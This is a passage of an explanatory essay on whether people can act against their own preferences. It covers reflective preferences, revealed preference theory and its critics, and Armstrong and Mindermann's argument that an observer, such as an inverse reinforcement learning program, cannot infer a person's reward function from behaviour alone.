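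Greenie could follow the idealised self who most resembles her present self. Horne objects that her present self has no special authority, since its ignorance and confusion were the reason for idealising her. Alternatively, the idealised selves could vote. Some voting system would probably produce an answer, but Greenie would be unlikely to work it out. She would also have little reason to be moved by it, because the selves who voted for an action might have had conflicting reasons.

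Horne proposes instead that Greenie should follow the advice of whichever idealised self she would choose to be if she could see them all. That self acts like a trustee, using its own judgement to look after her interests.

This seems to leave the final decision to the same confused person we were trying to improve. Horne replies that the idealisation has already made all the candidates well informed and coherent, so it does no harm to let Greenie pick the one that appeals to her most.

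Horne also assumes that there is a fact about which one Greenie would pick, and acknowledges that the problem would remain unsolved if there weren't. The assumption seems doubtful. A choice between entire lives is at least as likely to depend on the chooser's mood, or on what she considers first, as Leila's will is. Greenie might choose the banker in a week when she couldn't pay her rent and the marine biologist after a holiday by the sea. If so, she creates a reflective preference by choosing, which she may be entitled to do. But if she already works at a bank, we can't say that she has been acting against a reflective preference to be a marine biologist.

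### Which preferences are fixed in advance?

A middle position is that only some reflective preferences are fixed before the agent reflects. A preference is fixed in advance if she would reach it by every way of reflecting that she has no good reason to reject. She has good reason to reject hypnosis, or a book that persuades her by deception, but not reading the same two essays in the opposite order.

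Carlsmith's problem partly applies here too, because people can disagree about which procedures she has reason to reject. It is less serious, though, because we don't have to find a single best procedure, and a disputed one matters only if including it would change the answer.

The electricity customer's preference for the cheapest tariff is fixed in this sense. One could say that she has no preference until she compares the prices, since she may never have thought about that particular tariff. But once she sees that the electricity is identical, she has nothing left to decide, so by paying more she acts against a preference she already had.

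Priya's preference is fixed only within limits. If she sold the mug for $2 because she misread the price, she would be making a mistake by her own standards, but at $5 she may have no preference that her choice could contradict. Leila's case is similar if she starts at 50%. Leaving everything to a casino would go against what she already cares about, whatever order she reads the essays in, even though the right division between strangers and relatives isn't settled.

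Someone who thinks reflection discovers preferences could object that Leila must have some deeper leaning. If a hundred copies of her read the essays in random orders and with different amounts of sleep, perhaps seventy would end up favouring strangers, and we would learn something about her from that. But the other thirty would have read the same essays just as carefully, and it would be hard to convince them that they had misunderstood themselves.

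This position also suggests how an experiment could distinguish discovery from creation. Most researchers have asked people to reconsider their choices in only one way. They would learn more by asking similar people to reconsider in different ways and checking whether those people reach the same answer. Kahneman's theatre-ticket question is a simple example because he compared both orders, though he described only an informal observation.

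Sometimes a person has to act on someone else's preference even though that preference isn't fixed. Infante and colleagues discuss a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. Some economists would correct the answers by assuming that the patient had misjudged the probabilities. But the survey stated the probabilities, and a patient who has just read that a risk is 1% will presumably say so if asked.

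Infante and colleagues don't object if the doctor adjusts the answers simply because she needs a consistent set to work with. They compare her to an economist whose model gives every job seeker one home, and who therefore has to pick an address for someone with two. The doctor hasn't discovered what the patient really prefers, any more than the economist has discovered where that person really lives.

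Someone can act against a preference even if she created it by reflecting. Suppose Leila reads the strangers essay first, settles on 75%, and still endorses that figure a month later. Her solicitor then sends her a form that leaves everything to her relatives unless she ticks a box, and she signs it without reading it. She has acted against her reflective preference. If she had signed the form before she read the essays, she might have been careless, but she would not have been acting against a preference for 75%.

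## Can preferences be defined by behaviour alone?

Leila's signed form leaves everything to her relatives. An economist who saw only the form would infer that she preferred this to giving strangers a share. Leila would call her signature a mistake. If behaviourists about preference are right, it is hard to see how it could be one, because she would have no preference apart from her choices that the signature could conflict with.

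### How economists tied utility to choice

Nineteenth-century economists explained purchases by utility, which many of them took to be a quantity of pleasure, though nobody knew how to measure it. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and others replaced this quantity with a ranking, so that utility numbers recorded only the order of a consumer's preferences. In 1938, Samuelson proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and starting from what people buy. He derived much of the standard theory of demand from the weak axiom, which rules out choosing x over y on one occasion and y over x on another.

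The weak axiom guarantees a consistent ranking if an observer can see choices from every combination of options, as with Ann and Ben. Real shoppers face only the combinations that prices and their incomes allow. A shopper might buy x when she could have afforded y, buy y when she could have afforded z, and buy z when she could have afforded x, without ever directly reversing a choice. No utility numbers fit these purchases, because x would need a higher number than itself. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the axiom to forbid such circles of any length. He showed that a consumer who obeys the stronger rule buys just what someone maximising a utility function would buy. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases. Economists now routinely fit a utility function to observed choices and use it to predict choices from new sets of options.

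Historians disagree about whether Samuelson ever thought that preferences *are* choices. Guala (2019) points out in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* that the phrase "revealed preference" does not occur in Samuelson's 1938 article. Samuelson introduced it ten years later, and the word "revealed" suggests that choices are evidence of something else.

### A method, a limit on evidence and a definition

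"Revealed preference theory" can mean the method that Houthakker and Afriat developed for deriving a utility function from choices. It can also mean the view that economists should test their theories only against choices and ignore what people say, how they feel and what brain scans show. Or it can mean a definition, on which "she prefers x to y" just means that she does or would choose x when y is available.

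An economist could use Afriat's method to estimate a shopper's preferences from her purchases and then ask her whether the estimate is right. Using the method therefore doesn't commit anyone to treating choices as the only evidence of preferences, or to defining preferences by choices. Only the definition conflicts with the idea that people can act against their own preferences.

The definition is also narrower than the behaviourism that once dominated psychology, which covered every state of mind. An economist who accepts it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and be describing how she feels about wine, as long as she holds that "preference" means something different in her models.

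### Why define preference by choice?

The best-known recent defence is *The Case for Mindless Economics*, by Gul and Pesendorfer (2005). Schipper (2010), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, quotes a later version, where they write that in the standard approach "the terms 'utility maximization' and 'choice' are synonymous". They argue that a new psychological theory adds nothing to economics unless it predicts new choices, in which case economists can test it by watching what people choose.

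Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reply that scientists constantly use one kind of thing as evidence about another. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Two theories might fit all the pots equally well but differ on who did the cooking. Likewise, even if choices were the only evidence economists had, it wouldn't follow that their theories were only about choices. The available evidence also tends to grow, as it did in biology when microscopes improved.

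Schipper gives the example of a black box that selects x when it could have selected y. Gul and Pesendorfer's definition implies that x is better for whatever is inside. If we then learned that the box contains a machine, most economists would hesitate to say that x made the machine better off, even though its choices have not changed. Observing more choices would not reveal what is in the box, because for any finite set of options, one can list what a person would choose from each combination and build a machine that looks up the answer. So when economists treat a person's choices as a sign of her welfare, they already rely on knowing that she is a person.

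Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, presents a more persuasive case for defining preferences by behaviour. People choose from habit, on impulse, from a sense of duty or after long deliberation, and researchers have fruitfully applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. If preferences are patterns of choice, the same theory can cover all these cases, and economists don't have to wait for psychologists to agree about what goes on inside the chooser.

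Her main argument starts from her own breakfasts. One morning she drinks coffee, and the next, before an important meeting, she drinks tea. Her flatmate can easily explain that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to keep her nerves down on the second day. An economist who labels the options "coffee" and "tea" will find that her preference has reversed. To get a consistent ranking, he must describe the options in much more detail, such as coffee on a day with no meeting, when there is plenty left and no tea drinker around to impress.

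Thoma doubts that people usually form attitudes to options this detailed. Her liking for coffee and wish to stay calm are real states of mind that explain what she drinks. But they aren't the preferences in the economist's model, which she thinks we should treat as a convenient description of her choices.

This defence does not affect most of the conflicts described in earlier sections. Thoma can agree that a smoker really wants to stop, that this wish is a state of mind, and that lighting a cigarette goes against it. She would just not call the wish a preference in the economist's sense.

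### The diner who eats wasabi

Suppose a diner eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is mashed avocado. She could have left it on the plate, so an observer who looks only at what she did will conclude that she prefers eating wasabi to leaving it. He will expect her to accept wasabi the next time someone offers it, but she will probably refuse. To infer her preference from her choice, he needs to know what she believed.

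Guala gives a case in which two people make the same choice from opposite preferences. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but believes Vesuvio is closed tonight, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent goes there too, because he likes it better. This problem didn't arise in Samuelson's theory, which assumed that shoppers know all about the goods they are buying.

Behaviour alone, such as the bets people accept, can't define beliefs either. A man who bets on his own football team may expect it to win, or may just enjoy having money on it. We can infer his belief from the bet only if we already know what he wants, so we can't infer either beliefs or preferences from behaviour without first knowing the other.

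In an earlier paper, *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), Thoma accepts that economists must say something about beliefs, but only when they describe the options. They should describe each option as the chooser believes it to be, and include a feature if believing it absent would change her choice. Preference is still defined as choice, but between options as the chooser sees them. On this view, the diner chose "a spoonful of avocado" over nothing, and we can predict that she will refuse wasabi once she recognises it.

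Critics object that this reintroduces mental preferences under another name. The diner believes that the spoonful is green, that it came in a white dish and that it will taste of avocado. Only the taste belongs in the description, because only the taste would change what she does. The obvious reason is that she cares about the taste and not about the dish. So an economist who follows Thoma's rule has to find out which features matter to the chooser, and someone who believed in mental preferences would want to know the same thing.

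This objection is not decisive. Thoma's rule depends on whether the diner would still eat from a blue dish, and an experimenter can find that out by changing the dish, without asking why the colour makes no difference. Guala's simpler objection is harder to avoid. An economist who has to know what people believe is using the kind of psychological concept that behaviourists set out to eliminate. Thoma's theory may be workable, but it defines preference by behaviour and belief together.

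Behaviour also doesn't reveal preferences that nobody can act on, such as the preference that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico, an example from *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. Rubinstein and Salant describe a game in which two players each pick a or b. Both like it best if they both pick a, next best if they both pick b, and least if they differ. Each player's choices can show that he wants to match the other, but he never chooses between the two matching outcomes, because he controls only his own move. A behaviourist can ask what he would do if he controlled both moves, but the answer isn't a fact about any choice in the game.

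Even when someone can choose between outcomes, we need an assumption to infer from her choice which outcome she would want if she had no choice. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) describes an imaginary person who always chooses cake over a painful death, but would be happiest if someone imposed the painful death on her without offering a choice. Nothing she chose could refute this description. We reject it because it is absurd as an account of what a person might want, so even the simplest inference from choice to welfare depends on some prior idea of what people might want.

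### Can a pattern cause the choices in it?

People usually explain choices by preferences. For example, someone orders falafel because she prefers vegetarian food. But if her preference is just her pattern of ordering vegetarian food, the explanation seems to be that she orders it because she orders it.

Vredenburgh's *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2019) answers that an explanation can fit a fact into a larger pattern without naming a cause. Thoma traces the idea to the economist Ian Little, who in 1949 imagined someone objecting that a map of people's behaviour can't explain that behaviour if it is drawn from nothing else. Little replied that a map of England explains the terrain of England, although the map-maker used only the terrain.

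Little's comparison is fair but limited. Someone who learns that the falafel order is one of two hundred vegetarian orders can predict the next one. But the pattern doesn't explain what caused the orders, just as a map of a range of hills doesn't show what pushed them up. Sometimes we want to know the cause. If a doctor wants to help Ann stop smoking, it matters whether she smokes from craving, from habit or because she thinks it worth the risk, and all three could produce the same record of cigarettes.

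Other defenders of the behavioural definition try to keep the idea that preferences cause choices. On one widely used theory, X causes Y if changing X, without directly changing anything else, would change Y. One choice can then cause another, as when deciding not to turn on the gas leads someone not to light the stove. Under expected utility theory, someone who chooses coffee over tea should also choose a 50% chance of coffee over a 50% chance of tea. Perhaps the first choice causes the second.

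But suppose somebody jogs her elbow so that she picks up the tea. This changes her first choice but nothing else about her. She will surely still go for the coffee when offered the two coin tosses. To change both choices, we would have to change whatever in her produces them, which is what most people mean by her preference.

A more defensible behaviourist view is that the situation causes the choice, and a preference describes which situations lead to which choices. Another of Guala's examples tests this view. Neither Tony nor Vincent gives money to the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Vincent hates Christmas fairs. Tony expects nobody else to give, and regrets that the fair won't take place. If the neighbours started giving, Tony probably would too, but Vincent wouldn't.

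The behaviourist can describe the difference by saying that Tony gives in situations where he expects others to give. But this description relies on his expectations, just as the wasabi case relied on the diner's beliefs. It also leaves Tony's regret unexplained. If his preference is a state of mind, we can see why regret is a sign of it, even before the neighbours have done anything. A behaviourist could only report that people who express such regret have tended to give later, which may be enough to predict giving but doesn't explain its connection to regret.

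### The argument from error

The most direct objection uses the cases that have run through the earlier sections:

1. If a person's preference is just a pattern in her choices, none of her choices can go against her preference.
2. Some choices do go against the chooser's preference.
3. So a preference is not just a pattern in choices.

Köszegi and Rabin describe an unusually clear example of the second step. A fair coin has come up heads six times in a row, and a gambler can bet on the next toss. A correct bet on heads gives her a 55% chance of winning a dollar, while a correct bet on tails gives her a 45% chance. Betting on heads therefore wins 27.5% of the time, and betting on tails wins 22.5% of the time. She bets on tails. If she prefers a better chance of a dollar to a worse one, and doesn't care which side of the coin pays her, she must think the chance of tails is above 55%. She believes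 tails is "due", a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy.

A behaviourist can dispute the second step by saying that the gambler made no mistake, because she has a taste for betting on tails after a run of heads. Or he can dispute the first step by saying that a single choice can go against the pattern that a person's other choices form. How good this second answer is depends on which choices make up the pattern.

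### Describing the options more finely

To deny that the gambler erred, the behaviourist treats "a dollar won on tails after six heads" as a different prize from "a dollar won on heads after six heads". When options are described in this much detail, the gambler's choices are consistent, just as the breakfast choices in Thoma's example are once we mention the meeting.

The two redescriptions are equally easy to write down, but we can learn more from one of them. Suppose that after six heads the gambler prefers to get blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails she prefers the reverse, and if she has seen no tosses she doesn't mind which way round it is. If we know that she commits the gambler's fallacy, we can work out that she likes blueberries better, because she puts them on the side she thinks more likely. If we instead credit her with special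 tastes about coins, we have to add another special taste for each kind of berry, and we still can't tell which berry she likes better.

The redescriptions also differ in what would happen if the chooser learned more. Thoma can know everything about caffeine and meetings and still drink tea before meetings. The gambler would probably stop favouring tails if she became convinced that past tosses don't affect the next one. If she still favoured tails, and cheerfully gave up money for the pleasure of betting on a change, we should start to believe that she has this odd taste. But a behaviourist who decides which descriptions to accept by asking what she would do after correcting her beliefs is doing more than redescribing the options.

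### Treating mistakes as noise

Defining preferences by patterns of behaviour leaves room for occasional mistakes. If a man takes the aisle seat on nineteen flights and once clicks on the window seat by accident, his pattern is to take the aisle, and the twentieth choice is an error. Allowing for such errors would also account for some of the experimental results, since the students in Benjamin's study mostly became less erratic when they reconsidered their retirement choices.

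But many errors aren't random. The gambler favours tails after every run of heads, and Maya keeps her first door in every game. If the most frequent choice fixes the preference, people who make the same mistake every time prefer what the mistake gets them. Rubinstein and Salant describe someone who is given two candidates' files, stacked in alphabetical order, and always picks the top one without reading either. His choices contain no random error, but even after watching a thousand of them, an observer would wrongly conclude that he firmly prefers candidate A to candidate B.

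Dietrich and List recall that behaviourism lost influence in linguistics partly because of a similar point about mistakes. Noam Chomsky argued that children learning to talk don't make errors at random, as they would if they were learning by trial and error. They hardly ever make some logically possible mistakes. Systematic errors, including the gambler's, need to be explained by what the person making them is doing.

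### Counting more of what people do

The behaviourist's best reply is to look at more behaviour. An observer who swaps the order of the files will see that the choice depends on position rather than on the candidate. Maya keeps her door, but she also asks to switch after watching 300 games. Some gym members pay for an incentive to exercise more than they otherwise would. People who break a rule of consistency sometimes choose to have the rule applied for them, or revise their choices when they see the conflict. If a preference is a pattern in *everything* a person chooses, including her second thoughts, her precautions and the rules she picks, then lighting a cigarette can go against her preference, and the first step of the argument from error fails.

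Köszegi and Rabin write that preferences are "revealed in behavior, even if they are not implemented by behavior". Suppose a woman bets a small sum that she will exercise rather than watch television next week, and would choose in advance to make exercise her only option. When the week comes, she watches television. Her bet suggests that she expected to exercise, and her advance choice suggests that she wanted to. Researchers can identify both her mistake about her self-control and the goal she failed to reach from her behaviour alone.

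Köszegi and Rabin treat beliefs and utilities as real mental states and experiences, rather than defining preferences as behaviour. They use wider behaviour as evidence, but they also rely on assumptions that no single choice could prove, such as that people prefer more money to less.

Anyone who defines preferences by behaviour must say which behaviour counts when a person's behaviour is inconsistent. Köszegi and Rabin discuss a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic, and would commit herself to this if she could. When labour comes, she asks for the anaesthetic. Perhaps she couldn't imagine beforehand how bad the pain would be, in which case her later choice is better informed. Or perhaps she had judged the pain correctly, but couldn't carry out her plan when she felt it. Her behaviour fits both explanations, but the first favours her later choice and the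 second favours her earlier one.

Observing more behaviour might help. If women who have already given birth still want to bind themselves, ignorance of the pain becomes a less likely explanation, though people may forget how bad a pain was. But the behaviourist needs a reason to look for this evidence, and merely counting choices doesn't provide one. We care about women who have been through labour because they know what they are choosing, and we want to give more weight to informed choices.

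A behaviourist could reply by building the weighting into the definition: what a person prefers is whatever she would choose after an hour's quiet thought, or after a good lesson, with these conditions fixed before seeing the results. A preference would then depend on hypothetical choices, just as a vase's fragility depends on what would happen if someone dropped it. This definition is right about Maya if a good teacher would get her to switch, and about the addict who decides to quit whenever he thinks calmly. Anyone who talks about reflective preferences has to specify some conditions, even if they seem arbitrary. A behaviourism that includes hypothetical choices can therefore distinguish what someone does from what she would endorse, for reflection that people can actually carry out.

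### When nobody could carry out the reflection

Suppose a chess player has a winning move that neither teaching nor reflection would lead her to find. A behaviourist can reply that she would still accept a sealed envelope that was certain to contain a winning move, so her behaviour can show that she prefers whichever move wins. The rules of chess then determine which move that is, without any further facts about her. This is a good answer, but it still depends on her beliefs, because we have to know that she takes the envelope in order to win.

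The answer doesn't extend to the retirement saver, because no envelope could contain "the best portfolio" until something determines what is best for her. We could define it as the portfolio she would choose if she reasoned flawlessly about forty years of risks, but that flawless reasoner is imaginary, so we have to decide which of the saver's traits she keeps. Presumably she should keep the saver's dislike of losing money but not the saver's mistakes about inflation.

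A saver's actual choices result from both her preferences and her beliefs. If she leaves most of her money in cash, she may dread losses, or she may not realise how much inflation will reduce its value. The behaviourist defines her real preferences as what an imaginary, fully informed version of her would choose. But to construct this imaginary saver, he must first know which explanation is right, so he would have to know her preferences already in order to define them.

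A lesson doesn't raise this difficulty, because nobody has to decide in advance which tastes and habits Maya keeps. She takes the lesson as she is, and we see what she chooses afterwards. When the reflection is impossible, we can't observe her choice. "What she would choose" then describes the behaviour of an imagined Maya, whom we made up according to our view of what she wants. Behaviour alone therefore can't define her preferences in such cases, even if some of them are definite.

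### If preferences are not choices, what are they?

Dietrich and List defend mentalism about preference, the view that preferences, like electrons, are real but not directly observable. Choices are good evidence for preferences, but so are people's remarks and expressions of satisfaction. Mentalism does not require economists to study brains. Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that nobody should try to reduce the theory of choice to neuroscience, because facts about minds belong to a higher level of description than facts about nerve cells.

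Their account of mental states is functionalist. A state is a belief if it represents the world to the agent, and a preference if it motivates the agent's actions. It doesn't matter what the state consists of, so a functionalist can ignore the details of psychology, just as a behaviourist does. Thoma objects that the preferences in economic models don't function as ordinary desires do, because they concern options far more detailed than anything people think about. A functionalist can reply that a person's preference is the whole mechanism that makes her drink coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, even if only part of it operates on any given morning and she is never aware of it all.

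This reply makes functionalism more informative than a record of past choices. Suppose an observer sees Thoma only on quiet days and concludes that she always prefers coffee. His conclusion fits every choice he has seen, but it is false of the mechanism that produces them, as her choice at the next meeting will show. But behaviourists who count hypothetical choices can say much the same, so they and functionalists mainly disagree about whether a preference helps to produce choices or only describes them.

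Functionalism has a different difficulty in accounting for divergence. If a preference is whatever motivates action, then the unwilling addict's craving seems to qualify, since it moves him to take the drug. To count his wish to stop as his preference instead, a functionalist has to add to the role that defines a preference, for example by requiring that the state guides his plans and persists when he thinks about it calmly. A functionalist can do this, but it is these additional requirements that allow a gap between preference and choice, since calling preferences mental states isn't enough to do so.

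Daniel Hausman takes a preference to be a total comparative evaluation, a judgement that ranks one option above another given everything the agent considers relevant. He also holds that people choose the option they rank highest among those they believe they can have. The petrol drinker and the diner fit this account easily, because they acted on mistaken beliefs. The man who stays in front of the television while judging it better to go to bed doesn't fit, because on Hausman's account he can't have ranked bed first and also chosen to stay up. So a mentalist can rule out some conflicts between preference and choice as firmly as a behaviourist does.

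Against Hausman, Thoma argues that people rarely carry out such thorough evaluations. Hausman himself calls a complete ranking of one's options a "remarkable intellectual achievement". If preferences had to be conscious judgements of this kind, the theory of choice would apply to very few choices.

Guala rejects both behaviourism and mentalism. He thinks preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different causes. In his example, Tony once fell ill after eating a pepperoni pizza and has refused pepperoni pizza three times since. The first time his stomach turned, the second time he remembered the illness and decided against it, and the third time he refused out of habit. Guala says Tony had the same preference throughout, though each refusal had a different cause.

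In that example the causes are all psychological, but Guala argues that they needn't be. A hiring committee has three members, who rank the candidates as follows:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Smith | Jones | Brown |
| 2 | Brown | Smith | Jones |
| 3 | Jones | Brown | Smith |

If the committee votes on two candidates at a time, Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. A car buyer's choices can form the same kind of cycle if she compares cars on comfort, speed and price and always takes the one that wins on two of the three. Getting her to weigh all three features together could help. The committee's members each have consistent rankings, and the cycle comes from the voting rule, so removing it would require changing the rule. Guala concludes that psychologists can explain the buyer's preferences but not the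 committee's, and that it is unhelpful to call both mental.

A functionalist could say that the committee has a kind of mind. Guala answers that saying so would be useful only if one science could explain the preferences of people, committees, crabs and robots, which he thinks unlikely.

The comparison with dispositions helps explain how behaviour can diverge from preferences. A fragile vase packed in foam doesn't break when dropped, but it is still fragile. Similarly, Ann could be disposed to refuse cigarettes and yet smoke because a craving interferes. But she is also disposed to smoke when the craving comes, and Guala's account doesn't determine which disposition better represents her. For the committee, the question may have no answer. Brown beats Smith, Smith beats Jones, and Jones beats Brown, so if two candidates face each other first and the winner then faces the third, the third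 gets the job. Asking the committee to think again with a different candidate entering last would only change the winner.

### Predicting choices and knowing what someone wants

Economists can still use "preference" as a name for patterns of choice. A finance ministry that wants to know how much revenue a cigarette tax will raise needs to predict how many packets people will buy at the new price. It may predict this quite well without knowing how many buyers wish they didn't smoke. For that purpose, a definition by choice is simple, applies to every buyer, and doesn't require the ministry to settle what each of them would think on reflection.

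The ministry can't use the same definition to work out whether the tax would help smokers get what they want. If "preference" means a pattern of purchases, smokers prefer to smoke by definition. An economist who concluded from this that the tax frustrates them would have switched back to the ordinary sense of the word, in which a person can prefer one thing and do another. Gruber and Koszegi compared two models that fitted the same evidence about smokers' behaviour but supported different taxes.

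A restaurant manager who has seen twenty diners eat wasabi because they mistook it for avocado can correctly expect the twenty-first to do the same, and order more wasabi. But a friend at the table who knows it is wasabi will move it out of reach, because the diner wants avocado.

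## Can observation of behaviour recover the preferences behind it?

Even if preferences are more than patterns of choice, an observer might hope to discover them by watching someone for long enough, in enough situations. In inverse reinforcement learning, a formal version of this task, a program infers a person's goals from what they do, usually so that a machine can pursue the same goals. Most such programs assume that the person acts optimally apart from random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer about someone whose mistakes are systematic and unknown to the observer.

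### Four explanations of one habit

Martin drinks a bottle of wine every evening. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, his policy, π, is the rule that gives his action in every situation he could face. His reward function, R, assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, according to how good it is by his own goals. His planner, p, is whatever turns those goals into actions, including his biases and limits. So

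p(R) = π.

The observer sees π and wants to know R. At least four pairs of planner and reward function fit Martin's evenings:

| Planner | Reward for drinking | Reward for abstaining | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational: takes the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | drinks |
| Perverse: takes the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | drinks |
| Indifferent: drinks whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | drinks |
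| Weak-willed: takes the higher reward unless wine is within reach, and then drinks | 0 | 1 | drinks |

A friend who wanted to help Martin would leave him alone if the first explanation were true, and would take the wine away if the second or fourth were. If the third were true, the friend's choice would make no difference to Martin.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that observers always face this problem. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that produces the same policy from every reward function. Martin's policy therefore rules out no reward function, not even one that rewards only playing the trombone, which he has never touched.

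Watching Martin for longer would not reveal his preferences, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what he would do in every possible situation, including the precautions he would take and the choices he would make after a lesson. Suppose he asks his wife every morning to hide the wine, and searches the house for it every night. He could be a weak-willed man who wants to stop drinking, or a man who wants to drink, becomes confused about this every morning, and thinks clearly again by evening.

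Preferences are easier to infer if the observer knows that the person is perfectly rational. By watching her in enough different environments, the observer could narrow down her reward function until only unimportant differences remained, such as whether every reward is doubled. But if the observer doesn't know how a person turns her goals into actions, they can always attribute a surprising action to her planning instead of her goals.

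Anyone who acts on Martin's behalf without knowing his goals risks a large loss. Suppose a friend decides each evening whether Martin drinks, and rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the largest possible loss per evening is 2. If the friend always pours the wine and Martin's goals favour abstaining as strongly as possible, the loss is 2 every evening. Always refusing is just as bad if his goals are the opposite. Tossing a coin limits the average loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that no strategy can guarantee a smaller loss, since whatever the friend does, some reward function makes the loss at least half of the worst possible one.

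### Would the simplest explanation be the right one?

Some of the explanations of Martin's drinking look contrived, and scientists routinely reject contrived explanations. For example, infinitely many curves pass through the same five points on a graph, but if the points lie on a straight line, we draw the line. Armstrong and Mindermann make the more surprising claim that favouring simple explanations does not solve the observer's problem.

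They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. Take any planner and reward function that together fit Martin's policy. A program can calculate the policy from them and then, with a few more instructions, build three other pairs that fit equally well:

- an indifferent planner that always produces this policy, with a reward of 0 for everything
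- a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else
- an anti-greedy planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the same rewards made negative

These three pairs are only slightly longer than the shortest possible pair, but none of them is a believable account of Martin. With the indifferent planner, he has no goals. With the greedy planner, his only goal is to do exactly what he does, so he can never make a mistake. With the anti-greedy planner, he always fails at everything.

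Simplicity doesn't determine the direction of Martin's goals either. From any pair (p, R), we can build (−p, −R), where −p is a planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then does what p would do. The two reversals cancel, so the policy stays the same. If Martin is a weak-willed man who wants to abstain, the reversed pair describes a man who wants to drink, undermines himself every morning and succeeds every evening. The reversed account needn't be any longer, since a rule for minimising penalties is as short as a rule for maximising rewards.

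The argument depends on the language programs are written in, because a program's length does. Someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the true account of Martin, which would make that account the simplest. For any two languages, there is a limit to how much the lengths can differ, but some pairs have an arbitrarily large limit. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can carry out steps such as reversing a sign or setting all rewards to zero. This restriction seems fair, because ordinary programming languages meet it and only somebody who already knew Martin's goals could design a language with a ready-made symbol for them.

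They also conjecture that any account of a person that other people would find reasonable is much more complicated than the shortest one. They support this partly with anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A complete account of a person would have to state how strong this bias is in her case, and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, as they do about Allais's lotteries, so a particular account includes information about whose idea of rationality it relies on.

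This part of the argument is weaker. It shows that a reasonable account of Martin would be complicated, but his behaviour is complicated too, and the argument doesn't show that there is a shorter way to generate it. The shortest program that behaves like Martin may be one that represents his goals and makes his mistakes. The indifferent pair would then have to contain that whole program and a little more. Even a small difference in length could matter, because the usual way of weighing explanations by simplicity halves an explanation's weight for each extra binary digit. An account ten digits longer would get about a thousandth of the weight.

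If the conjecture is false, simplicity may rule out the indifferent and greedy planners. It still wouldn't rule out the reversed account, which is about as short as the original. Assuming that people get what they want more often than not doesn't help either, because Martin hides the wine about as often as he drinks it. To choose between the two accounts, we have to decide whether he makes his mistake in the mornings or in the evenings.

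### What observers have to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", assumptions about the reward function or the planner that nobody could deduce from observation. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree. Since people are in the same position as any other observer, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some of these assumptions.

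They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is a little loose, because "Martin wants to stop drinking" is a claim about what Martin wants, not what he ought to do. But someone who calls Martin's mornings clear-headed and his evenings a lapse is applying a standard of good thinking that no record of his actions contains.

Later work has mostly accepted the result and looked for assumptions strong enough to be useful. The obvious one is that the planner is known and nearly rational. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a proof that even this assumption does not fully determine the reward function. Adding a bonus for arriving in a situation and subtracting a matching amount for leaving it changes the reward function but not the person's best course of action.

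Suppose Nadia brushes her teeth on 90% of nights. She finds it slightly tedious and does it to avoid toothache. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trivial way to fit anyone's behaviour perfectly, which is to set the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Brushing gets log 0.9, or about −0.1, and not brushing gets log 0.1, or about −2.3. According to these numbers, Nadia simply likes brushing. The trivial reward, r̂, is related to her true reward, r, by

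r̂ = r + δE[V(next situation)] − V(present situation),

where V is how good a situation is for her, counting everything she expects to follow from it, E is an average over what might happen next, and δ is her discount factor. In other words, the trivial reward already includes the benefit of healthy teeth, and credits it to the brushing.

Both reward functions predict the same behaviour until Nadia's circumstances change. If a dentist gives her a coating that prevents decay for life, her true reward function implies that she will stop brushing, and the trivial one implies that she will carry on. An experiment that changes her circumstances can therefore help to tell the two apart, provided we know how she plans. If we don't, the experiment reveals less, because she might carry on brushing either because she enjoys it or because she hasn't understood what the coating does.

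An observer who doesn't know someone's beliefs can infer them by treating her goals as known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a serving player whose reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Researchers can use her choices to estimate what she believes about her chances, if they also assume that those beliefs have a fairly simple form. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns that when a travel model leaves something out, the rewards it estimates may reflect people's beliefs and constraints as well as their preferences. For instance, a commuter who drives because she has never heard of the new bus route would appear to dislike buses.

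*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests first observing people in tasks where the researchers already know the goal. Researchers might ask Nadia to reach a marked exit in a maze, note her wrong turnings, and use them to interpret her wrong turnings in mazes where she chooses her own exit. They then don't need to describe her planner in advance, but they do need to make the substantial assumption that her mistakes have the same causes in both kinds of maze.

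### How economists choose their assumptions

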